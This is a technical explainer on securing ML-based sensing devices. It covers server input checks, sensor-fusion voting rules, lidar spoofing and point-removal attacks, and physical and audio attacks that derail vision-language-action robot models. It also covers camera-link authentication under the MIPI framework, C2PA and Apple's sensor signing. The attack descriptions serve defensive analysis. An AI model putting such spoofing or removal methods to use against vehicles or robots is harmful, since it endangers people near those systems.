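| Memory-safe parser | Prevents overflows, but not every crash | No effect | No effect |
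| Rate limit | Slows repeated crashes, but not a single attack | Slows attacks that need many queries | Slows it |
| Short answers and general error messages | Gives away less about the server's memory | Makes queries less informative | Makes queries less informative |

A strict format restores much of the protection that a closed system loses when it connects to a server. The manufacturer knows what its camera produces, so the server can reject everything else. In the simplest case, the camera sends an uncompressed greyscale frame of exactly 307,200 bytes, so the server can check the length and needs no decoder. A compressed format saves bandwidth but requires more checks, such as a maximum file size and an exact width and height. OpenCV's developers added limits on width, height and total pixels after Xiao and colleagues reported the flaws they had found.

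The server also has to enforce these limits before it does any other work. A 1-megabyte limit on request size would have stopped the 3-megabyte request that crashed Triton. vLLM downloaded videos from web addresses in messages, which a server has no reason to do when its camera sends its own pictures.

Every route into the server needs the same checks. NixOS's vulnerability tracker describes a vLLM bug in which the server processed at most 32 frames of a video by default, but did not apply this limit to videos sent as a series of JPEGs. One request with thousands of JPEG frames could use up the server's memory. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2302* (2026) gives this flaw a severity score of 7.5.

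Stevens and colleagues tested another filter, which rejects any picture that a second image library, PIL, cannot open. Of 3,197 pictures that crashed OpenCV, seven got through (0.22%, although the paper gives 0.0022%). An attacker can choose one of those seven every time, so the low percentage is weak evidence of security. The filter also accepts the valid JPEG that hides a face. A second library can introduce new problems, as in vLLM, where PIL's error message leaked the memory address.

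An isolated decoder runs in a separate process without access to the network, secret keys or the model's results. It returns only a fixed-size block of pixels. If an attacker takes over the decoder with a malformed picture, they can control its output pixels, but anyone who can submit a picture could already do that. The process has to restart for each customer, or one attacker could alter the next person's picture.

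Memory-safe languages would have prevented the palette overflow, because they check that a program stays within the memory it has reserved. But they do not prevent a program from running forever or using too much memory. In one of the 15 flaws from 2017, a crafted sound file could trigger an endless loop in numpy, a Python library. Python is memory-safe, and so is the part of vLLM that failed to limit the number of frames.

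Rate limits work best when the real device needs few queries. If a door camera is limited to 100 pictures a day, an attack with 200 queries takes two days, and one with 307,201 takes more than eight years. An attacker who can imitate 1,000 cameras could finish the longer attack in just over three days, so a per-camera limit is useful only if the server can tell the cameras apart.

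## Do more sensors make spoofing harder?

A reading from another sensor might expose a well-formed picture that misrepresents the scene, which strict formats and query limits on a server don't catch. Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate. It makes some attacks harder and others easier, depending on what the device does when the sensors disagree.

### Two rules for combining sensors

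Suppose the person detector also has a sensor that detects body heat. The manufacturer can make the device report a person only if both sensors detect one, or whenever either does. Suppose an attacker fools each sensor with probability 0.1, independently of the other.

Suppose an attacker has a 0.1 probability of fooling each of two sensors, independently. If the system reports a person only when both sensors detect one, creating a phantom person requires fooling both, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Hiding a real person requires fooling at least one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. If a detection by either sensor is enough, the probability is 0.19 for creating a phantom and 0.01 for hiding a real person.

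| Rule | Phantom person succeeds | Hiding a real person succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor only | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two must agree | 1% | 19% |
| Either of two is enough | 19% | 1% |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |

With two sensors, strengthening protection against one attack weakens protection against the other. A majority vote among three sensors improves protection against both, because the attacker has to fool at least two. If each sensor independently has a 0.1 probability of being fooled, the attack succeeds with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

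The better rule depends on which error does more harm. Detecting a person who isn't there wastes some electricity in an office, while a car that fails to detect a pedestrian may kill somebody. Peri and Wool's stop-sign attack assumed the car used the either-is-enough rule.

All these figures are based on the assumption that the attacks succeed independently. A coordinated attacker can break that independence by preparing both attacks for the same moment and place. Suppose that whenever the attack on the camera works, the one on the heat sensor works 80% of the time. If both sensors must agree, the phantom attack now succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, eight times as often as before. Coordination doesn't make hiding a person easier, because fooling one sensor was already enough.

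Real systems compare positions as well as yes-or-no answers. In a review of attacks on self-driving cars, *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) distinguish two main designs. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the system matches the detectors' results, for instance by checking that the boxes two detectors draw around an object overlap enough in the image. In early fusion, the system combines the sensors' measurements before detecting any objects.

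### How false pulses change a lidar's measurements

Much of the research on fusion concerns cameras and lidar. A lidar fires a short laser pulse and measures the time t until its reflection returns. The distance is

d = c · t / 2

where c is the speed of light. The division by two accounts for the trip out and back. An echo after 200 nanoseconds comes from 30 metres away. Repeating the measurement in many directions produces a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of reflecting surfaces.

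*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) explains that a lidar's receiver can't distinguish the echo of its own pulse from any other light that arrives while it is waiting. If an attacker's stronger pulse arrives 100 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, the lidar records a point at 15 metres.

The attacker has to know where the lidar is pointing at each moment to create a false object. A light detector picks up the lidar's pulses, and a signal generator uses the known scan pattern to time the false pulses. The earliest attack, from 2015, sent recorded pulses back. It could not place an object closer to the car than the attacker's equipment, because a relayed pulse always arrives late.

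Attackers can also remove real objects from lidar data. Lidars discard echoes from closer than a minimum distance, and *You Can't See Me* (2022) describes an attack that places false echoes inside that zone. The real object's points disappear along with the false ones, even in a mode that records several echoes per pulse.

High-frequency removal needs no synchronisation with the lidar. A lidar with a range of 200 metres waits about 1.3 microseconds after each shot, so a laser that fires a million times a second gets at least one pulse into every waiting period. The false pulses scatter the object's points to random distances, so its shape is lost.

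### What changed with newer lidars

*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023; presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024) tested real hardware from nine lidar models. Earlier studies had used almost only one older model, the Velodyne VLP-16. With better optics and electronics, the team injected more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16's point cloud, up from about 200 in previous work, and could draw the outlines of cars and people.

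The attacker could make false points form a chosen shape on only one of the nine lidars tested, the VLP-16. Many newer lidars vary the timing of their shots at random, mainly to avoid interference from other lidars. If the attacker's timing is off by 100 nanoseconds, the false point lands 15 metres from its intended position. Some lidars also give their pulses a fingerprint, probably a particular gap between two pulses, and reject echoes without it.

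Random timing does little against high-frequency removal because the attack doesn't depend on timing. Fingerprints were a better defence until Sato, Suzuki and colleagues found a way to fire the same laser more than 25 times as often (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, 2025). Their device lets the laser cool while the lidar is scanning elsewhere. With so many pulses, some match the gap in the fingerprint by chance. On three commercial lidars, the attack removed over 96% of the points within an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high.

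The team also built a roadside device that uses an infrared camera to find a lidar and a motor to follow it. It could aim at a car travelling at 60 km/h from 110 metres away. Ordinary high-frequency removal succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is its braking distance. The version that defeats fingerprints worked every time until the car was 40 metres away. Previous physical tests had reached at most 15 metres and 5 km/h.

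In a separate test, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues used the removal attack to make a vehicle controlled by self-driving software crash into a mock car. They ran the test at 5 km/h, at night, on a private road. The vehicle carried a Velodyne VLP-32c, an early lidar model without the newer protections. No single test combined high speed, a fingerprinting lidar and self-driving software, though the team demonstrated the parts separately.

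*D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) studies injected points, which need exact timing, and calls random timing an effective defence. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) studies the removal of points and says that neither timing changes nor fingerprints are enough. It tries instead to recover the real points from the full light signal, which contains more information than the finished point cloud. The fingerprinting chip described earlier chooses new random parameters for every shot, so even an attacker who knows the design can't predict them.

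These defences deal with false laser light. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) instead describes attacks that use radio interference on a lidar's receiving circuit, internal monitoring sensors and beam-steering parts, so a check on incoming pulses may not catch every attack.

### Attacks on cameras and lidar together

A single camera measures direction well but distance poorly, because a small car nearby and a large one further away can cover the same pixels. Hallyburton and colleagues exploited this in 2022 with the frustum attack, named after the pyramid-shaped region of space that a patch of the image covers. They placed false lidar points in front of or behind a real car, but within the frustum for its part of the image. The false points were consistent with the camera image, which showed a car in that direction, so the fused system accepted the wrong distance.

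According to Duke Pratt School of Engineering's *WARNING* (2022), a few points could move a car's apparent position by several metres. Repeated shifts could make cruise control react as if the car ahead were braking or speeding up. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues list Hallyburton's physical test as stationary, at up to 5 metres. The attack also assumed that about 200 points could be placed in a chosen pattern. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues later achieved this only on the VLP-16.

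Miroslav Pajic, who led the Duke research, saw little risk of people setting up lasers to attack passing cars, but much more risk in military settings. He suggested stereo cameras, which estimate distance from two viewpoints. Hallyburton cautioned that software for deciding whether stereo and lidar data agree, and what to do if they don't, had not been sufficiently validated.

The frustum attack needs a real car in the camera's view. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) proposes faking the whole object by projecting a false image with an infrared laser and injecting matching lidar points. The attacker would have to estimate how the target vehicle's camera and lidar are aligned and get both signals into the same fusion cycle, which lasts about a tenth of a second.

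Khan and Hasan edited 400 scenes from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, instead of building this equipment. In each scene they inserted a picture of a car or pedestrian and a matching cluster of points 20 to 40 metres ahead. The system detected 342 of the 400 phantoms (85.5%), including 88% of the cars and 83% of the pedestrians. Its average confidence was 0.75 for cars and 0.56 for pedestrians, with a threshold of 0.5.

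This is weaker evidence of a flaw in fusion than it looks. The phantoms came from recordings of real objects, so the test partly measured the detector's ordinary ability to recognize objects. Khan and Hasan also report no results for false lidar points alone, a false image alone, or false points and a false image that don't line up. PointPillars, the network they used for detection, can find objects from lidar points without an image. Without those comparisons, it is impossible to tell how much coordinating the false points and image contributed.

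Khan, Islam and Hasan's review covers 48 studies from 2019 to 2025 and sorts their attacks into 20 methods. Only a few involve attacks on sensor fusion. The reviewers also found little real-world testing, a tendency to run short experiments and a lack of defences that check whether sensors agree. Their demonstration of a combined infrared and lidar attack is another simulation by two of the same researchers, so it adds little independent support for the 85.5% figure.

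### Robots that act on images and speech

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs a robot's movements. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four such models against eight physical attacks. Six targeted cameras, using laser glare, projected images, coloured stripes, radio interference and sound-induced blur. The other two used inaudible signals to drown out the spoken instruction or add a false one.

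The team ran most of the tests in a simulator, adding each attack's effect to the images at three strengths. In tasks that varied the arrangement of objects, strong laser glare cut OpenVLA's success rate from 84.7% to zero, but π0's only from 96.8% to 57%. Lu and colleagues say π0 and two other models were more resilient because they use several cameras. That is plausible, but these models also differ from OpenVLA in design and training.

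Extra cameras did not protect spoken instructions from attack. With the speech drowned out, all four models succeeded in at most 10.2% of the tasks in which one scene allowed several goals. When a false instruction told the robot not to move, the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA built to follow language more closely, fell from 97.6% to 7% in one set of tasks and to zero in the other three. The same instruction had little effect on π0-fast.

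The researchers then attacked a real Franka robot arm that had two cameras and a microphone. Its task was to pick up a block and put it somewhere else. The table gives the number of successes in ten attempts.

| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Laser glare | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Projected image | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Purple stripes from radio interference | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
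| Displaced picture from radio interference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coloured stripes from a laser | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Blur from ultrasound | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Instruction drowned out | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| False instruction | 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Under the camera attacks, the arm completed 12 of 240 attempts, 11 of them with π0. Lu and colleagues say the results closely match the simulation, but under several attacks the real arm did far worse. Purple stripes hardly affected π0-fast in the simulator, yet it failed all ten real attempts. The advantage of several cameras largely disappeared on the real arm. Ten attempts per cell is a small sample, and zero successes could still mean a true success rate of up to 26%, but the overall pattern is too strong to be chance.

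As a defence, the team used adversarial training, which meant retraining the models on data, 30% of which contained simulated camera attacks. For OpenVLA, the largest gain was against medium-strength blur, where success in one set of tasks rose from 0% to 66.6%. The training helped little against displaced pictures, where success in the same tasks rose from 0.6% to 3.4%. Performance without an attack dropped by about 3 percentage points. The team reports these gains only in the simulator and only against the kinds of attack used in training.

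Training on one kind of disturbance may not help with another. In *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, Guo, Wu and colleagues tested 17 disturbances to robots' actions, instructions, surroundings and observations. Models trained to withstand visual disturbances were no more robust to the other kinds. Models that tolerate changes in lighting may also lose colour information, as suggested by the title of a 2026 paper on light attacks by Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, *Lights, Camera, Malfunction: When Illumination Robustness Leaves VLA Models Blind to Color*.

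### Checks over time and against physics

A device can also compare each reading with earlier ones, because real objects don't appear from nowhere or jump sideways. Suppose a lidar scans ten times a second and a frustum attack makes the car ahead appear 5 metres closer from one scan to the next. A real car would need an extra 50 metres per second of speed to move that far in a tenth of a second, so software can safely reject the reading.

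An attacker can spread the same shift over 5 seconds. From d = ½ · a · t², the apparent deceleration is then only 0.4 metres per second squared, which is gentler than ordinary braking. A check on plausible motion therefore limits how quickly an attacker can change the estimate but doesn't prevent a slow change.

*D-SLAMSpoof* tests a defence of this kind for robots that work out their position from lidar. The defence suppresses sudden jumps in the estimated position, but its settings are hard to choose when the route isn't known in advance. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), the SilentDrift attack applies the slow approach to robot arms by adding small errors that accumulate over a planned series of movements without changing the overall plan.

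Waiting for several consistent readings also delays the reaction. If an object must appear in five scans, the delay is about half a second, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 8 metres. Waiting offers little protection from an attack that works scan after scan, as the removal attacks on moving cars did.

A more ambitious check uses a world model, a network trained to predict what will happen next. The check can flag a reading that doesn't fit the prediction or an action that would cause a collision. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* of a "predictive safety illusion", in which a confident but wrong prediction makes a dangerous action look safe. If the world model starts from the same false images as the robot, the check may allow a dangerous action.

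### When another sensor helps most

Fusion still makes many attacks harder. To make a false object appear to both a camera and a lidar, an attacker needs two devices, careful alignment and a clear view of both sensors, and Khan and Hasan have not yet demonstrated their version with hardware. Fusion helps most when the sensors respond to different physical effects. The same projected image can fool two neighbouring cameras, although using them as a stereo pair would help against the frustum attack.

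Robots already have a useful second source of input, their joint position sensors. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) compares the arm's position in the camera image with the position these sensors measure. One attack in the paper adds a phantom second arm to the image. In simulation, it reduced success rates to 1–7% for OpenVLA and 25–61% for π0. Light can't change a joint reading, so an attacker who only alters the image has to make it match the real arm's position to pass this check.

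If the person detector also had a heat sensor and both sensors had to agree, a photograph alone would not switch on the lights. An attacker could put a heater behind the photograph, which would take more effort but wouldn't be very difficult. Requiring agreement would also let someone hide from the detector by blocking only the heat sensor. As with motion checks on phones, a second sensor adds little if the attacker controls the device itself.

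## Can a device prove that data came from its own sensor?

A device can prove that a frame came from its own sensor if the sensor holds a secret key and uses it to mark each frame before the frame leaves the chip. The mark does not prove that the frame accurately represents the scene in front of the sensor.

### From a handshake to a tag on every frame

Protection begins at start-up, when the sensor and the processor authenticate each other. Each holds a private key and a certificate in which the manufacturer vouches for the matching public key. Each proves that it holds its private key by signing a random number from the other. An adapter that feeds in HDMI video has no certified key, so it fails authentication. The processor has to authenticate itself too, or an attacker could connect a genuine sensor to a laptop and negotiate keys with it.

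A handshake alone would not help much, since an attacker could let the real sensor complete it and then switch to another source. The two chips therefore also agree on a session key k, a secret that they use only until the next restart. With it, the sensor computes a message authentication code (MAC) for every frame:

t = MAC_k(counter, frame)

The counter goes up by one with each frame. The sensor sends the counter, the frame and the tag t. The processor repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key k, and accepts the frame only if the result equals t and the counter is higher than the last one.

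Suppose an attacker records frame 500, which shows an empty room, and sends it again after frame 900. The tag is still correct, but the counter is too low. If the attacker changes the counter to 901, the tag no longer matches, because the counter is used to calculate the tag.

| Attack | What stops it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting another video source at start-up | Authentication | The source has no certified key |
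| Switching sources after the handshake | Session key | The new source can't compute valid tags |
| Altering pixels on the cable | MAC | The tag no longer matches the frame |
| Repeating a frame from the same session | Counter | The processor has already passed that number |
| Playing a recording from an earlier session | New session key | The old tags used a different key |
| Watching the pictures | Encryption | The attacker sees only scrambled data |

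Encryption is optional because it protects privacy but does little against false data. In a common method, the sensor combines each bit of the picture with a bit of a secret stream, so flipping an encrypted bit flips the same bit of the decrypted picture. An attacker who knows that a pixel has the value 20 (00010100 in binary) can turn it into 200 (11001000) by flipping the five bits that differ, without learning the key, and the receiver can detect the change only by checking the MAC.

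The counter protects the order of the frames but not their timing. An attacker on the cable could delay each frame by 1 millisecond more than the one before. After 2,000 frames, or just over a minute at 30 frames a second, frames would be reaching the processor two seconds late, with every tag and counter still correct. The processor has to compare the number of frames received with its own clock to detect the delay.

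### The MIPI Camera Security Framework

The MIPI Alliance has standardised a version of this scheme, which its *Introducing the MIPI Security Framework* traces to a group that began work in 2019. Carmakers had made vehicles hard to break into but left the electronics inside largely open to anyone who did, and the group considered this unacceptable for self-driving cars. It first set out to secure the long connections between a car's cameras and its computers.

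The framework's handshake uses SPDM, an existing protocol for authenticating hardware components. Manufacturers can require one or both chips to prove their identity, using either certificates or a shared secret key installed beforehand.

MIPI Alliance's *MIPI Camera Security Framework* describes two ways to carry the tags. Service Extensions Packet (SEP) adds a header and a footer to each packet or frame, and can send a tag for each message, data type or frame. The simpler Frame-Based Service Extensions Data (FSED) adds up to three packets to each frame and supports only one tag per frame.

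With one tag per frame, the processor can't verify the first row until the last has arrived. At 30 frames a second, this wait can last 33 milliseconds, during which a car at 60 km/h travels about half a metre. More frequent tags shorten the wait but add data. A full tag from AES-CMAC, one of the framework's two MAC algorithms, is 16 bytes long. Adding one to every 1,920-byte row increases the data by 0.8%, not counting headers.

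The framework has two sets of algorithms, both based on the AES cipher with 128-bit or 256-bit keys. The "efficiency" set uses AES-CMAC without encryption and suits simple sensors that send less than about 2 gigabits a second. The "performance" set uses AES-GMAC, with optional encryption, and is meant for faster sensors with dedicated circuits. With CMAC, a chip has to finish each 16-byte block before starting the next, while GMAC lets it process many blocks at once.

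The person detector would fall far below the dividing line. A greyscale camera that sends 30 frames a second at 640 by 480 pixels produces 74 megabits a second. An 8-megapixel car camera that sends 60 frames a second at 10 bits per pixel produces 4.8 gigabits a second.

MIPI's tags protect data all the way from the sensor chip to the processor chip, so a bridge along the way doesn't need the key. MACsec, a common way of protecting Ethernet, secures each stretch of cable separately, so a bridge between two stretches handles unprotected data. Someone who had taken over that bridge could alter a picture, and MACsec would then protect the altered version on the next stretch.

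### Protecting only part of a frame

A manufacturer can also choose to protect only part of each frame, or none of it, and can change this setting from frame to frame. In *New Camera Security Framework Addresses Security Requirements*, Hawkes and Wietfeldt (2025), who both chair MIPI's security group, explain that manufacturers have this choice because image sensors produce huge amounts of data and the extra work of protecting it must fit within strict limits on bandwidth, power and heat. They don't give figures for how much bandwidth or power the protection uses, or how much heat it produces.

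Partial protection is risky if an attacker can predict which part it covers. If the tags always cover the middle of the picture, a false traffic light near the top goes unnoticed. It would be safer for the sensor to choose rows at random and keep its choice secret until the rows had passed. In their attack on a car's camera, Peri and Wool needed to alter 65 rows to produce a convincing red light. If the sensor protected a random tenth of the rows, an attacker who altered that many would miss all the protected ones with a probability of about 0.9^65, or 0.1%. An attacker who altered only a few rows would still have a fair chance of escaping detection.

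### Adoption so far

MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSE* dates Camera Service Extensions 2.0, the specification that protects pixel data, to April 2024. MIPI had planned to release the specification that protects the control channel in early 2024, but MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security* gives its release date as December 2025. An unprotected control channel is a serious gap because someone who can command a sensor may be able to stop it or change its settings without tampering with the pixel data.

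MIPI is also preparing an optional mode that halves the number of handshake operations, so that secure video starts sooner after power-on. This matters for a reversing camera, which has to show a picture almost at once. Only MIPI members have access to the security specifications, which makes independent review harder.

Synopsys, which licenses circuit designs to chip makers, offers one that implements the 2024 specification and also detects replayed data. *CMOS image sensor supports MIPI CSE 2.0 cybersecurity standard* (Traiger, 2025) reported that OMNIVISION's OX08D20, an 8-megapixel sensor for cars, supports the specification, with samples due in November 2025 and mass production in the fourth quarter of 2026. Carmakers are therefore only starting to get suitable parts, and a cheap door camera is unlikely to have them soon.

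### What a server needs beyond the tag

A MAC can prove a frame's origin only to the two chips that share its key. If the door camera forwarded a frame and its tag to the backend, the backend could not determine whether the sensor or the processor had made the tag, because both hold k. The ISP also changes every pixel after the sensor tags the frame, so the tag no longer matches the finished image.

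To convince a server that a picture came from its own sensor, a device needs a digital signature, which it creates with a private key and anyone with the public key can check. It also needs attestation, which is signed evidence of the hardware and software that handled the picture. C2PA, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, defines a format for such evidence. A C2PA record, called a manifest, accompanies a file and lists its origin and later edits. It contains a hash of the picture, a short number computed from all its data, so any later change to the picture can be detected.

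The value of the signature depends on where the device creates it. An ordinary app can sign only the pixels that the operating system gives it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can keep both the private key and the picture away from an operating system that an attacker controls. The TEE's evidence doesn't depend on what the operating system reports, whereas the motion and camera checks in face verification apps do.

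In *Signing Right Away*, Yejun Jang proposes connecting a protected camera link to a trusted execution environment (TEE). The sensor would encrypt and tag its frames, as in MIPI's framework. The TEE would check them, process the picture and sign a manifest before releasing the file. The manifest would record that the sensor passed authentication, which encryption it used and which firmware did the signing.

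Jang claims the design "guarantees" a picture's origin but built only a small part of it. The prototype had a Sony IMX219 camera, a reconfigurable chip (FPGA) that computed an AES-CMAC tag, and a Raspberry Pi that received the result. It left out the TEE, and C2PA signing is planned for a later stage. Because the FPGA computed the tag, the cable from the camera to the FPGA was unprotected.

The Raspberry Pi's receiver did not support the packet types that CSI-2 reserves for custom data, so Jang put the tag in a packet labelled as an unused picture format, with a special first byte. A standard would make this kind of workaround unnecessary.

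The prototype was also too slow to tag 30 frames a second. Tagging one frame of 1920 by 1232 pixels took about 10 million clock cycles, so that rate would have required a clock speed of at least 300 MHz, faster than the design could run. Jang concludes that the task isn't feasible on general-purpose FPGAs without dedicated encryption circuits.

That conclusion goes too far. At one byte per pixel, the frame contains 147,840 blocks of 16 bytes, so the design used about 68 cycles per block. AES with a 128-bit key has ten rounds, and a circuit that completes one round per cycle needs about 11 cycles per block. Such a circuit could do the whole job at a clock rate of roughly 49 MHz. The person detector's frames are much smaller, so even Jang's circuit could tag them at about 39 MHz.

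Jang describes the encrypted stream as passing through the ISP to the TEE for decryption, but an ISP can't fill in missing colours from encrypted pixels. Either the stream has to be decrypted before it reaches the ISP, which then has to be part of the protected area, or the TEE has to do the ISP's work. Jang cites an existing product that takes the first route, Truepic's Foresight, which uses the protected ISP and TEE in Qualcomm's phone chips to produce authenticated photographs.

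### Signing inside the sensor

If the sensor itself creates the digital signature, the server doesn't have to trust the processor. Researchers at ETH Zurich have built a chip that does this, according to PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* (2026). It signs images, video or sound at the moment of capture, and the user can store the signature in a public register for others to check. Cameras from Leica and Sony sign with C2PA in the main processor, so the signature doesn't protect data on the wire from the sensor. Manufacturers can add C2PA to existing cameras with new software, whereas the Zurich method requires new sensors.

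Apple (2026) put a similar idea into a mass-market product. Its Reference Image mode works only with the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro models, which went on sale on 18 September 2026. The sensor restarts in a special mode, signs the pixels immediately after capture and prevents its own firmware from changing them. The phone's security processor, the Secure Enclave, signs details that come from outside the sensor, such as the zoom setting.

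Raw pixels still need demosaicing and lens correction, so Apple stores the signed raw data as a "secure digital negative" and processes it later on its own servers. TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026) reports that the servers first check both signatures and confirm that the two chips belong to the same phone. They then produce a JPEG and sign it with two methods, one meant to resist future quantum computers.

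A signature alone doesn't show when the camera took a picture. Apple's servers therefore issue signed timestamps, which a phone collects every 15 minutes on average. The most recent timestamp before the photograph goes into the record as the earliest possible time of capture, and a new one afterward sets the latest possible time. A picture taken at 10:07 might carry proof that it was taken between 10:00 and 10:08. If the phone has been offline for three days, this window can be three days wide.

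That is good enough for a news photograph but not for a door lock, which would accept a picture of a resident taken several minutes earlier. To prevent this, the door camera's backend could send a new random number for each visit, which the sensor would sign together with the pixels. The rest of Apple's arrangement would suit the door camera well. The sensor would sign the raw frame and the backend would process it, so neither the camera's main processor nor its owner could replace the picture without invalidating the signature. The camera would have to upload larger files, but the extra data is modest for one still picture per visitor.

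Surveillance cameras usually sign video later, after encoding it. Professional Security's *Media Signing Add-on* describes an optional specification for doing this from ONVIF, the industry body for network cameras. In Capital's *Revoluție în supravegherea video împotriva manipulării digitale*, Andrei Gavriliu, an engineer at the camera maker Axis, explains that the camera computes a hash of every encoded frame, signs the hashes together with other details, and places the result in the video stream. A viewer can then see whether a sequence is authentic, unsigned, altered or missing pieces. This helps detect edits to a recording, but it doesn't reveal a false picture that entered over the camera's internal cable before signing.

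### Challenging an active sensor

These signatures don't help if the false signal reaches the sensor from outside, as light or sound. Active sensors, such as radar, lidar and the ultrasonic sensors in a bumper, can test for this because they send out energy and measure what returns. If the sensor occasionally skips a transmission, any signal it picks up during the pause must come from another source.

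PyCRA, which Shoukry and colleagues proposed in 2015, is a challenge-response scheme in which the sensor stops transmitting at random times and checks whether it still receives a signal. An attacker can't know in advance when to stop. Suppose a parking sensor is set to send 20 pulses a second but skips each one with a probability of 5%. An attacker who keeps transmitting regardless has a 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, chance of going undetected for 3 seconds.

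An attacker who waits for each pulse before sending a false echo is harder to catch, because the attacking device sends nothing when the sensor is silent, just as a real object would return no echo. An attacker who has to keep up a continuous signal needs time to switch it off, so a sensor that measures quickly enough can detect the leftover energy. However, an attacker with faster electronics may stop before the sensor takes its next reading.

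For lidar, the check would therefore detect a laser that fires constantly to erase objects, but not necessarily one that fires in response to each lidar pulse. Detecting the attack would show that the lidar was unreliable, but it wouldn't restore the missing points needed to identify what was in front of the car.

A camera that only receives light has no emitter to switch off, but the door camera could flash an infrared lamp at random moments and check that the scene brightens. A recording fed in over the cable would probably fail this test, but a printed photograph would pass because it would brighten too.

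### Keeping the picture inside the sensor

Warden and colleagues instead propose machine learning sensors, which keep the raw data and the model inside the sensor module. Their person sensor would have just three pins, two for power and one that carries a high voltage while somebody is present. A remote attacker who broke in through the detector's Wi-Fi software then could not watch the room or overwrite a frame before the model read it.

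Warden and colleagues are mainly concerned with privacy and ease of use. Anyone who wants assurance that a device can't spy has to examine all its software, and the next update may make the results worthless. An inspector could concentrate on a sealed module instead. They also want each module to have a public datasheet that describes its model and training data. They name a vision module from Qualcomm and a motion sensor from Bosch as early products that partly implement the idea.

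The three-pin version has no protection against somebody who opens the case, since they can make it report a person by holding one wire at a high voltage. But a module could easily protect such a short message with a tag. "Person present" and a counter fit into one 16-byte block, while tagging a whole frame from the person detector means processing 19,200 blocks.

A sealed model is harder to correct, however. If someone finds a printed pattern that hides people from it, the manufacturer needs a secure way to update the module or has to replace it. The rest of the device can't check the image for signs of an attack, because the image never leaves the module. This design suits a light switch better than a door camera, whose owner usually wants to see who was there.

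### Valid signatures on false pictures

The simplest way to defeat a camera that signs its footage is to point it at a screen. The What Digital Camera article *Caim 1 camera aims to prove footage is genuine* says that cryptographic authentication can't rule out a staged scene, and Gavriliu acknowledges the same limit in his company's cameras.

Apple also uses a neural network on its servers to check whether the data have the characteristics of iPhone sensor output, according to Engadget's *Here's how the iPhone 18 Pro's Apple Reference Image tech works*. This could expose forged data signed with a stolen key. There's little reason to expect it to catch a photograph of a screen, because those data do come from an iPhone sensor.

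The sensor also computes a valid tag for a frame if the interference reaches the pixels first. That includes laser stripes on a rolling shutter and, if Zhang, Wang and colleagues are right about the cause, the rainbow bands from radio waves. Interference on the cable comes after the sensor has tagged the frame, so a lost row that would have turned part of the picture purple now makes the whole frame fail its check. The attacker can no longer use cable interference to change the model's input but can still block it, so the manufacturer has to decide what the device does without a picture.

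Keys can also leak. *Signing Right Away* cites the security firm ElcomSoft, which announced in November 2010 that it had broken Canon's image authentication system and in April 2011 that it had broken Nikon's. The firm had extracted the signing keys from the cameras' firmware, and anyone with such a key can sign any picture on an ordinary computer. A TEE or a protected chip makes extraction harder, and giving each camera its own key limits the damage if one leaks.

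Protecting the key does not stop a camera from signing a picture it did not take. In 2025, a Nikon camera reportedly put valid C2PA credentials on such a picture through a function that combines several exposures. The security design therefore has to cover every function that can put pixels into the picture before signing.

The manufacturer can revoke the affected signatures after a failure, but only once someone notices the forgery. Apple can revoke the signature on a single image or on every image from one sensor, and says it can do so without seeing the pictures or identifying the photographer. Revoking every signature from a sensor also discredits the genuine pictures it took, which would matter to a journalist whose phone had been stolen and misused.

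### Repairs and the owner's control

A processor that accepts only approved sensors also gives the manufacturer control over repairs. MIPI lists "illegitimate or substandard components" among the threats its framework should prevent. That is a sensible aim in a car's braking system, but the handshake checks only whether a recognized authority has certified the sensor, not how well the sensor works. It therefore rejects a good sensor from an unapproved maker just as it rejects a bad one.

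Apple records at the factory which sensor belongs to which phone. This stops an attacker from taking a genuine sensor out of one phone and using it elsewhere to sign false pictures. A repairer who fits a working sensor from another iPhone would presumably also disable Reference Image unless Apple recorded the new pair. Homeland Security Newswire's *Chip-Processing Method Could Assist Cryptography Schemes to Keep Data Secure* describes a tighter pairing. MIT engineers made two chips from one piece of silicon, so that both contain the same random physical fingerprint and can authenticate each other without storing the secret anywhere else. The engineers intend it for pairs that nobody needs to separate, such as a sensor pill and the patch that reads it. If a door camera used such a pair, a fault in one chip would make both useless.

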